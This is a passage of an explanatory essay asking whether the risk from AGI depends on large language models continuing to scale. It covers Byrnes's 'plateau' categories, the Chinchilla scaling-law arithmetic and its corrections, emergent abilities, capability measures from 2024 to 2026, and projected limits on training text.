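# Whether the risk from AGI depends on continued scaling of large language models

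## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act with tools. AI companies have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Several of these companies hope scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Some researchers think AGI could kill most of humanity or leave humans without control over their future.

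Because LLMs are the AI that people know, many judge the risk from AGI by how LLMs are doing. They reason that LLMs will stall, so AGI is far off, so nobody needs to worry about it now. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes this as a popular objection and answers that the conclusion doesn't follow even if one grants the premise about LLMs. Assessing his answer requires separating the several forecasts that the objection combines.

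### Four claims

1. Scaling continues: companies can go on adding computation, data and parameters, and LLMs go on improving as they do.
2. Scaled LLMs become AGI.
3. AGI comes soon.
4. AGI is dangerous.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next. *The AI Race*, a paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, calls game-playing programs, image generators and LLM assistants impressive but argues that today's deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) is a poor basis for AGI. Someone else may believe that a large enough LLM would be an AGI but not expect one soon, because they calculate that the world will run out of text or chips long before anyone can build it.

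Someone can also expect AGI soon without fearing it. Beren Millidge, whose essays the blog post *against doom and pause ai* collects, thinks that aligning current LLM-like agents (getting them to pursue what their makers intend) is fairly straightforward, and that standard research has a good chance of solving what remains. Anyone who agrees, and who expects AGI to be an agent of that sort, can expect it within a few years and worry little. But this reasoning applies only to agents that resemble LLMs. If LLMs stalled and a different kind of system became AGI, people who agree with Millidge would lose this reason for optimism, so they should see a stall as, if anything, bad news.

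The disputed inference negates each item on the list. Logicians call this denying the antecedent, because "if LLMs scale to AGI, the danger is near" does not imply "if they don't, it isn't". Two further premises would make the inference valid, namely that nothing else will reach AGI for a long time and that a distant danger deserves no work today. People defend both. The inference is also partly sensible, since LLMs are much further along than rival approaches, and a stall would remove the main reason for expecting AGI in the next few years.

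The stall itself is also uncertain. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, wrote that he would not be surprised if LLMs beat human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He would be equally unsurprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways.

### How an LLM is made

Developers build an LLM in stages. The first and broadest is pretraining. The network works through a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is its average surprise at the token that did come:

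$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the error at that position is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this for each batch of text, over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone programming them in. A "scaling law" usually means a fitted formula that predicts this error from the model's size, data and computation.

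A freshly pretrained model continues text, so developers teach it to answer questions by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a second model that imitates human ratings or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. While pretraining pushes a model to resemble its data, reinforcement learning pushes it towards results, some of which may not appear in any human text.

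The finished model can also spend longer on a question, which is called inference scaling. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may try one approach, drop it and try another. Its parameters don't change, but each answer takes more computation.

A forecast that "LLMs will stall" therefore has to cover growth in all three, because growth in the other two could continue if only pretraining stalled.

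### AGI and catastrophe

Forecasts for AGI vary considerably with how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Because the definition says "most" rather than "roughly all", a system could lack a fair number of human abilities and still meet it. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. In the survey that the RAND report cites, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

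So changing the target moves the date by 69 years, and Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the question alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since the same team report that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

"Catastrophe" in this debate means something on the scale of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Writers call the risk of it "x-risk" or "doom". A timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds AGI. The questions of whether scaling continues, whether scaled LLMs become AGI and whether AGI comes soon all bear on the timeline, while the question of whether AGI is dangerous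 concerns conditional risk. People who make the disputed inference use evidence about the timeline to conclude how much to worry, often without estimating the conditional risk.

### What "plateau" can mean

A plateau is a lasting stall short of AGI, and people use the word for at least three different situations.

Diminishing returns could end scaling. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of a model's remaining mistakes. An error rate of 10% would fall to 8% after the first increase, 6.4% after the second and about 5.1% after the third, which takes a thousand times the original computation. Each increase still reduces errors, but at some point nobody will pay for the next one.

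Another is exhausted inputs. Usable text, chips, electricity or money might run out while scaling still improves models. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* argues partly along these lines, saying that efficiency measures, such as handing simple tasks to smaller models, may delay the plateau but do not remove the fundamental constraints. The article also suggests that LLMs may be only the current plateau on a longer ascent, with breakthroughs in other branches of AI still to come, which gives little reason to stop thinking about AGI.

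The last is an ability that never appears. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who works mainly on the brain's algorithms, explains this most clearly in a correction he added in June 2026 to his 2023 post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He stands by the post but regrets the word "plateau". Chess engines, he points out, have not plateaued. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. Yet "chess engines ain't gonna take over the world". He now thinks he should have said that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others that a world-changing AI needs.

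Byrnes allows that one could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would level off at 50% on a test made half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. If the engine improves from solving 90% of the chess puzzles to 99%, its total rises from 45% to 49.5%. On a test of chess puzzles alone, the same engine would seem to be approaching a perfect score. Rising scores are therefore decent evidence against diminishing returns and exhausted inputs, but they are evidence against a missing ability only if the test requires that ability.

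This also makes the missing-ability view hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a new success was something LLMs could do anyway. They should therefore list tasks on which they expect LLMs to keep failing. In the post, Byrnes declines to argue his case because, he says, spreading his ideas about what powerful AI requires could bring it sooner if they are right. He gives some hints in the comments, where he names flexible hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones and revising them along the way) and reinforcement learning, which he considers far more central to human thought than to LLM training. At the time, reinforcement learning was, in his words, "just a fine-tuning step" for LLMs. Developers have since come to use it much more, so his doubts in 2026 cover a broader class of systems than his doubts in 2023.

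These differences affect what happens after a stall. A shortage of chips would also stall any rival approach that needs just as many. If LLMs stall only because they lack some ability, the chips already in data centres will be available to whoever works out how to provide that ability.

### Byrnes's map of the possibilities

Byrnes published the post in April 2023, about six weeks after the release of GPT-4. He uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that would radically change the world. This defines it by its effect, while definitions of AGI are based on competence. To show that transformative AI must be possible, he asks the reader to imagine algorithms like the brain's running on chips. They would be as insightful as any human but a hundred times faster, and there would be trillions of copies with robot bodies to operate.

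He sorts the systems that might get there into six categories, lettered A to F, by how much they differ from the LLMs of the day. A and B are LLMs proper. Systems at the A end would come nearly entirely from scaling, and the further a system is from A, the more its arrival depends on new algorithms. C is a broad class of systems that resemble LLMs or contain them. The categories past C cover quite different algorithms. D still relies on deep neural networks, while E departs from them, as the human brain does on his account (it has networks of neurons, but not "deep" ones). The Effective Altruism Forum's digest for that week, *Summaries of top forum posts (24th–30th April 2023)*, reduces the scheme to an LLM, something similar to or involving LLMs, and a quite different algorithm, which is detailed enough for most purposes.

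Byrnes coined the term "LLM plateau-ist" for someone who thinks that A and B, and usually C as well, will level off before they become transformative. Some hold this view on theoretical grounds, believing that LLMs are not built right for the job. Others hold it on empirical grounds, because today's LLMs don't impress them much and they expect data or computation to run out before future LLMs get far enough. Byrnes belongs to the theoretical camp. He gives F negligible weight and A and B low weight. He also gives C low weight, but with some nervousness, because it is broad enough to include things he has never thought of. He favours E, and suspects that he is the only full-time researcher on AI x-risk who does. He thinks the line between D and E matters little for safety. The systems he studies learn a model of the world and use it to choose actions that will earn reward, and such a system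 could fall under C, D or E.

He also offers a weaker version of the position, in which LLM progress only has to slow enough for some other approach to reach AGI first. One commenter under the post thought "LLM or not" was too blunt a distinction. One person might doubt only that a bigger copy of the current design will be enough. Another might doubt any transformer (the network design behind most LLMs) that learns by predicting text, but expect a transformer with a different training objective to succeed. A third might doubt transformer language models but expect a language model of some other design to work. All three would call themselves sceptics, but they would be watching for different developments.

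Byrnes thought people who held plateau-ism could infer little from it about when transformative AI would arrive. They could be fairly confident that it would not arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024, but should grow steadily less certain after that, because ten or twenty years is enough time for people to invent, refine and scale techniques that did not yet exist. In a separate exchange, someone said to him that AI winters (long slumps in the field) have lasted thirty years before, and that there is no guarantee against another. Byrnes agreed, but replied that this is the wrong threshold, because the mere possibility of a long stall cannot justify ignoring the possibility that there won't be one.

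Byrnes objects to writers who treat "it won't be an LLM" as though it meant "it won't be dangerous", because the case for worry is older than LLMs. One of his two examples is Venkatesh Rao's essay "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism". As Byrnes retells it, Rao takes some 7,000 words to conclude that a language model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, whereas an AI trained with a robot body might. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary, but grants it for the sake of argument. He says people will obviously build AIs with robot bodies sooner or later, and that Rao stops where he should start discussing whether those AIs will be dangerous.

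The other example is Sarah Constantin's "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is technically difficult and perhaps impossible. She denies only that this will happen soon and through scaled LLMs. Byrnes thinks she should have chosen another title. That is a little unfair, since many people use "doomer" to mean someone who expects the end soon, which she doesn't. But a reader who saw only the title would think she believes AGI is safe.

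Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a prominent doubter of LLMs, made a different argument in a Twitter exchange with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appears in the same forum digest. He proposed making AIs steerable by having them optimise set objectives as they run, and denied that matching those objectives to human values is particularly hard. He may well be wrong about that, but his argument is about the danger itself and does not depend on LLMs failing.

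People who worry about AI are partly to blame for the confusion. Byrnes observed in 2023 that many of them, when asked, say they put at least half their credence outside category C, but then talk and work as if all of it were in A. He mentions Yudkowsky as someone who is very confident of catastrophe but only moderately confident that an LLM will cause it, and suggests that people in that position try harder to say so. He thinks the charitable explanation is that the LLM scenarios are more urgent and easier to work on, and the uncharitable one is that some people act on beliefs other than the ones they profess.

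## What scaling laws predict, and what progress has shown

People who expect LLMs to grow into AGI and people who expect them to stall often cite the same graph, which plots the prediction error of many models against the computation used to train them. The points lie close to a smooth line that falls as computation increases. To make a forecast, people extend the line to models nobody has trained yet, then make a much less certain guess about what a model with that error could do.

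### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, gave the idea its modern form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. The error followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input, such as model size, by a fixed factor divides the error by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters lowered the error by about 5%, for small and large models alike. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth fortyfold changed the error only slightly. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest scales, though they noted that it must do so before the error reaches zero.

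"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that developers use most of any increase in computation to make the model bigger, rather than to train it on more text. It advised a developer with ten times the computation to make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers of the big models of the next two years took a similar approach. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same amount.

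*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong, using more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. In one experiment, the team fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models too small for their budget lacked capacity and models too large saw too little text, so the lowest error came at a size in between. The best sizes across the budgets implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier answer partly to Kaplan's team using one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments) for runs of every length, which overstated the error of the shorter runs. Kaplan's models were also much smaller.

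To test whether developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tests. So for two years, developers had built oversized models because they relied on a scaling law that correctly predicted improvement with scale but misjudged how to divide computing between model size and training text.

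The equal split, which comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter, has held up since, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only when nothing but the cost of training matters. A company that expects many users will train a smaller model on far more text, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

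### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, measured as average surprise per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will go on. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training. Together, these two terms are the reducible part of the error. $A$ and $B$ set how large they are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations.

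For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted error is 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes 100 times the computation. The size term shrinks by a factor of $10^{0.34} \approx 2.2$, to 0.038, and the data term by a factor of $10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$, to 0.086. The predicted error falls to 1.81, and its reducible part, the sum of the two terms, falls by almost exactly half, from 0.247 to 0.124.

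By the same calculation, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable error came from too little training text.

The 2022 constants were slightly off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's graphs and fitted the equation again. This gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$. The difference arose partly because the original paper had rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed. There were two signs of a problem in the 2022 results. The margin of error was so narrow that achieving it would have required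 some 600,000 training runs, and the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants give about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Error, 2022 constants | Reducible part | Error, corrected constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.247 | 1.97 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.124 | 1.89 | 0.069 |
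| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.062 | 1.85 | 0.030 |

With the corrected constants, which describe nearly the same runs as the 2022 constants, the first hundredfold increase removes 56% of the reducible error instead of half, so scaling looks slightly more effective. But the error floor is also higher. Under the 2022 constants, a hundredfold increase brings the error to 1.814, while under the corrected ones no amount of scaling could bring it below 1.817. The standard error on that floor is 0.03, so the difference between the two figures is too small to be meaningful.

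All of these numbers can change with how a model is built and trained. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of theirs depend on how text is split into tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for training methods with better exponents. Researchers would have to fit a new curve for a system that learned in a different way.

### Reliable progress or diminishing returns

An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14.4%. The hundredfold increase in computation raises this to 16.3%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. Measured this way, scaling looks very inefficient, since a hundred times the computation adds about two percentage points and the next hundredfold increase adds less.

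Yet the same table shows that each halving of the reducible error takes the same multiple of computation. Developers can also estimate the result before they train the model, which is unusual in research. Whether this counts as progress or diminishing returns depends mostly on whether the available computation grows exponentially.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, sets out the relation compactly. If a developer always divides the budget in the best way, the two exponents combine into one for computation, $C$:

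$$L - E \propto C^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

With the 2022 constants $\kappa$ is about 0.154, and halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the computation. With the corrected constants it is 0.178, and about 49 times is enough. Lu argues that the $C$ in this law stands for work done inside the model, whatever chips or shortcuts carry it out. Diminishing returns then take the form of a growing bill for electricity, hardware and time, which better efficiency can hold down. Suppose a developer spends the same physical resources every year and efficiency doubles every two years. By Lu's equations, with $\kappa = 0.154$, half of the reducible error remains after ten years. Without any efficiency gains, 69% remains. (Lu's own illustration uses an exponent of only 0.063, which makes progress far slower: 75% and 86%.)

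In practice, spending has grown as well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, grows roughly tenfold a year. The estimate combines yearly gains from cheaper hardware, larger investment and better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute grows a hundredfold every two years, which would halve the reducible error about as often. If growth in spending and efficiency stopped, the error would barely fall. The scaling curve is compatible with both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the limits on money, chips, power and data.

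### Extending the line

A curve that fits existing models may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own results, which made projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested their formula's forecasts and found them poor, with errors that grew as the predicted runs got further from the runs used for fitting.

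A deeper reason for caution is that curves that fit the same training runs equally well can give very different forecasts, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed in *Ambiguous Fits*. They fitted the formula to four published collections of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 for one collection and 146 for another. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had stopped short of the best fit. But in an artificial example where both curves were provably within 1% of the best possible fit, the estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

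The 2022 and 2024 constants for Chinchilla show how curves that fit the same data can give different forecasts. A curve with a low floor and slow improvement can look like one with a high floor and fast improvement over the range of the data, and the two diverge only beyond it. Some researchers report accurate long extrapolations. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a description of an open set of models, cites a 2026 study by Held and the Marin Community titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. A successful forecast shows that someone chose a good curve, but it doesn't help the next forecaster choose among curves that fit equally well.

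Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. If that growth continued, a factor of 14 in the computation LLMs need to reach a certain error would change the predicted date by about two years, and a factor of 146 by about three and a half. That uncertainty is acceptable for predicting the decade in which LLMs reach that error, but not for someone who expects the growth to end soon, because whether LLMs ever reach it might then depend on which estimate is right.

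### From error to ability

The risk from a model depends on what it can do, and the average surprise per token can hide large changes in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises its probability of getting that token from 1% to 90%. The surprise at that token falls from 4.6 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. That is a small fraction of the drop from 1.94 to 1.81, and too small to see on the usual graph. A model might also lower its average surprise by getting much better at predicting the style of recipes and sports reports, without learning anything useful to a scientist.

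Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, with models below a certain size scoring near chance and larger ones scoring well. Researchers call these "emergent abilities." If these jumps are real, nobody can forecast such abilities from the performance of smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), proposed that the jumps result from how researchers measure performance, and that smoother metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

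A test that marks only the full answer can make gradual improvement look sudden. In ten-digit addition, if a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. That is 0.1% at $p = 0.5$, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general case, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of scale and the test result jumps from 0 to 1 when that score reaches a pass mark.

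This is surely part of the explanation, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because many real tasks also have a threshold for success. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, and a program that is nearly right may not run.

It also doesn't account for every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at successive points in training, using two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. They scored the answers in three ways, two of them continuous: the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of its probabilities. By all three measures, the models improved only after their pretraining error had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports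 that small models trained to add, identical except for their random starting point, fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even on a continuous measure. A researcher who trains only one model at each size might therefore mistake the effect of a random starting point for a threshold.

Researchers also disagree about how large a jump in performance must be to count as emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses a criterion that divides the range of scores by the median change from one model to the next, and calls an ability emergent if the result exceeds 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a ratio of 8.5, so the ability would not count as emergent, even though most people would consider the rise from 20% to 90% a notable jump.

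Even gradual improvement can be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining error fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated erratically or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure the error could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. Some tasks scaled smoothly in one laboratory's experiments but unpredictably in another's. They also cite work by Caballero and colleagues on scaling laws that "break", where the formula that fits one stretch of the curve does not fit the next, so nobody can extrapolate across the break.

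Some of the disorder may come from small experiments. On a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in a group of models that covered a narrow range of pretraining error, and a clearer trend in a group that covered a wider range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that pretraining error tracks ability across different model sizes and architectures, provided that the training data stays the same. Companies seldom keep the data the same, because they have good reason to improve it from one model to the next.

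Forecasts of new abilities may improve. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for internal changes that come before a known ability and used them to predict when it would appear in small models. In one case, the precursor was visible early in training, while the ability was still absent. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism somebody already understands, a serious limitation for anyone worried about abilities nobody anticipated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains in ability are. One of its examples is that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, a gain that did not come from lower pretraining error.

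The weak link between error and abilities therefore does not favor either side. Neither a smooth fall in error nor a flattening would show whether an ability such as Byrnes's flexible planning will ever arrive.

### A forecast of a wall

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) tries to forecast scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Shukla treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI, fits an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%, and estimates that each tenfold increase in computation now raises the score by only one to two percentage points. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

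Any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten, since a model at 90% can gain at most ten more points. It is therefore more useful to compare the number of mistakes, and on that measure the essay's own figures look rather good for scaling. The essay puts the computation needed for 90% at about 10 billion petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations) and for 95% at 56 billion, so halving the number of mistakes would take less than six times the computation.

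The essay's headline figure of one to two points also fits poorly with its more detailed numbers. These put the gain from a tenfold increase at about 12 points at the current frontier, 3 points at ten times that scale and less than 1 point at a hundred times. A gain of one to two points would apply only somewhere between the last two scales.

The fit also has problems. Shukla anchored the curve to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't show whether a trend is bending. Shukla tried other families of curve, but the ones the essay lists all level off too, so the ceiling they share comes from the choice of families. Shukla also uses the wrong exponent, applying 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues to computation when it is their exponent for parameters. The matching exponent for computation is about 0.15, well outside the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. With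 0.34, the modelled error approaches its floor far too quickly.

Shukla is right that MMLU-Pro is becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models, and a company whose product needs only the skills it tests may not gain much from the next model. But Shukla claims only that scale alone has a limit, and expects further advances from longer reasoning, better architectures and later stages of training. The essay doesn't argue that this curve is a reason to stop worrying about AGI.

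### The record from 2024 to 2026

If test scores must flatten as they approach the maximum, judging whether progress has stalled requires harder tests or a scale without a ceiling. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a scale. Models take different but overlapping sets of tests, and Epoch uses the overlaps to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. As models near the top score on old tests, harder tests are used to tell them apart. Genewein and colleagues call this approach, known as benchmark stitching, a sound framework for extrapolating from mixed tests. A score on the index has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

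Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 125.8 to GPT-4, from March 2023, and 142.3 to OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, gives that model 167. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by almost 25 in the next 21. If progress had generally plateaued, the second increase would have been smaller.

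METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures models on tasks closer to real work. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that the horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction sets the trend back by about a month. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found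 a longer doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

Horizons can grow quickly even while the underlying improvement is slow. If a task consists of many steps and one failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to a half. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693. This is a simplification, since real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but it shows how a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test like MMLU-Pro, can make a tenfold difference to how long a model can work alone.

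METR's measure has now also reached its upper limit. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it can't measure reliably above that level with its current tasks. A flat line on METR's chart after that point might mean only that the tasks are too short, but it wouldn't confirm that the trend had continued.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, at the level of research. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, and a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But faulty questions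 can't plausibly explain so large a rise, so the scores don't show a plateau.

So LLM-based systems did not stall between 2024 and 2026, according to three quite different measures. This does not refute Byrnes's claim that LLMs will always lack certain abilities, because none of the measures was designed to test for those abilities. Mathematics and software are also fields where a machine can often check the answer, which makes training easier. LLM-based systems could be lagging at work that takes months and has no clear right answer, and these scores would be no lower.

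The record is less informative about pretraining, because each new model differs from the last in size, data, reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning time, and the scores reflect all of these at once. The faster rise in Epoch's index roughly coincides with the arrival of models such as o1 that reason at length before they answer. The scores could have been the same if gains from pretraining had nearly stopped while everything else improved quickly. Settling the question would require comparing successive frontier models straight after pretraining, on the same unseen text and with known training compute. Companies could do this today, but they rarely publish the results.

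## How long data, money, chips and power can keep growing

Scaling laws describe how models improve with more computation and data, but not how long companies can keep getting more of either. In November 2026, the expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years, concluded that limits are already affecting scaling. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways. The first is that scaling powered the main advances in generative AI over the last five years but is "running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and computation at answer time. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel reached this conclusion because new high-quality data is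 running short and computation for frontier models costs too much.

None of the panel's twelve takeaways includes a date for these constraints, so anyone who wants one has to work it out for each input separately. In the last takeaway, the panel says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. So the panel expects progress to draw on other sources, such as smarter algorithms, and does not predict that it will stop.

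### Text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how long the supply of training text will last. The researchers estimated the supply by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then discounted text too poor to train on and allowed for models usefully reading the same text more than once. This gave about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They estimated demand both by extending the past growth of training datasets and by working out how much text future computing budgets would call for. They projected that demand would catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032.

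A rough calculation with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a date inside that range. A model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and, by the $6ND$ rule, take about $2.7\times10^{28}$ operations to train. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that used all the text, 54 times as large as Grok 4's, would come two and a half years later, at the start of 2028. A company that trained a smaller model, on 100 tokens per parameter, would run out of text about a year sooner.

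After that, developers could still make models larger, but the data term in the scaling law would stop shrinking. For a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, limited size accounts for about 27% of the reducible error under the 2022 constants and about 54% under the corrected ones. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text could remove only that share. These figures extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit either set of constants, but they show why more chips would not fully make up for a lack of data.

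Developers can train models on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the value of further passes eventually fades to nothing. But repetition doesn't postpone the date when text is projected to run out, because Villalobos and colleagues had already counted it in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

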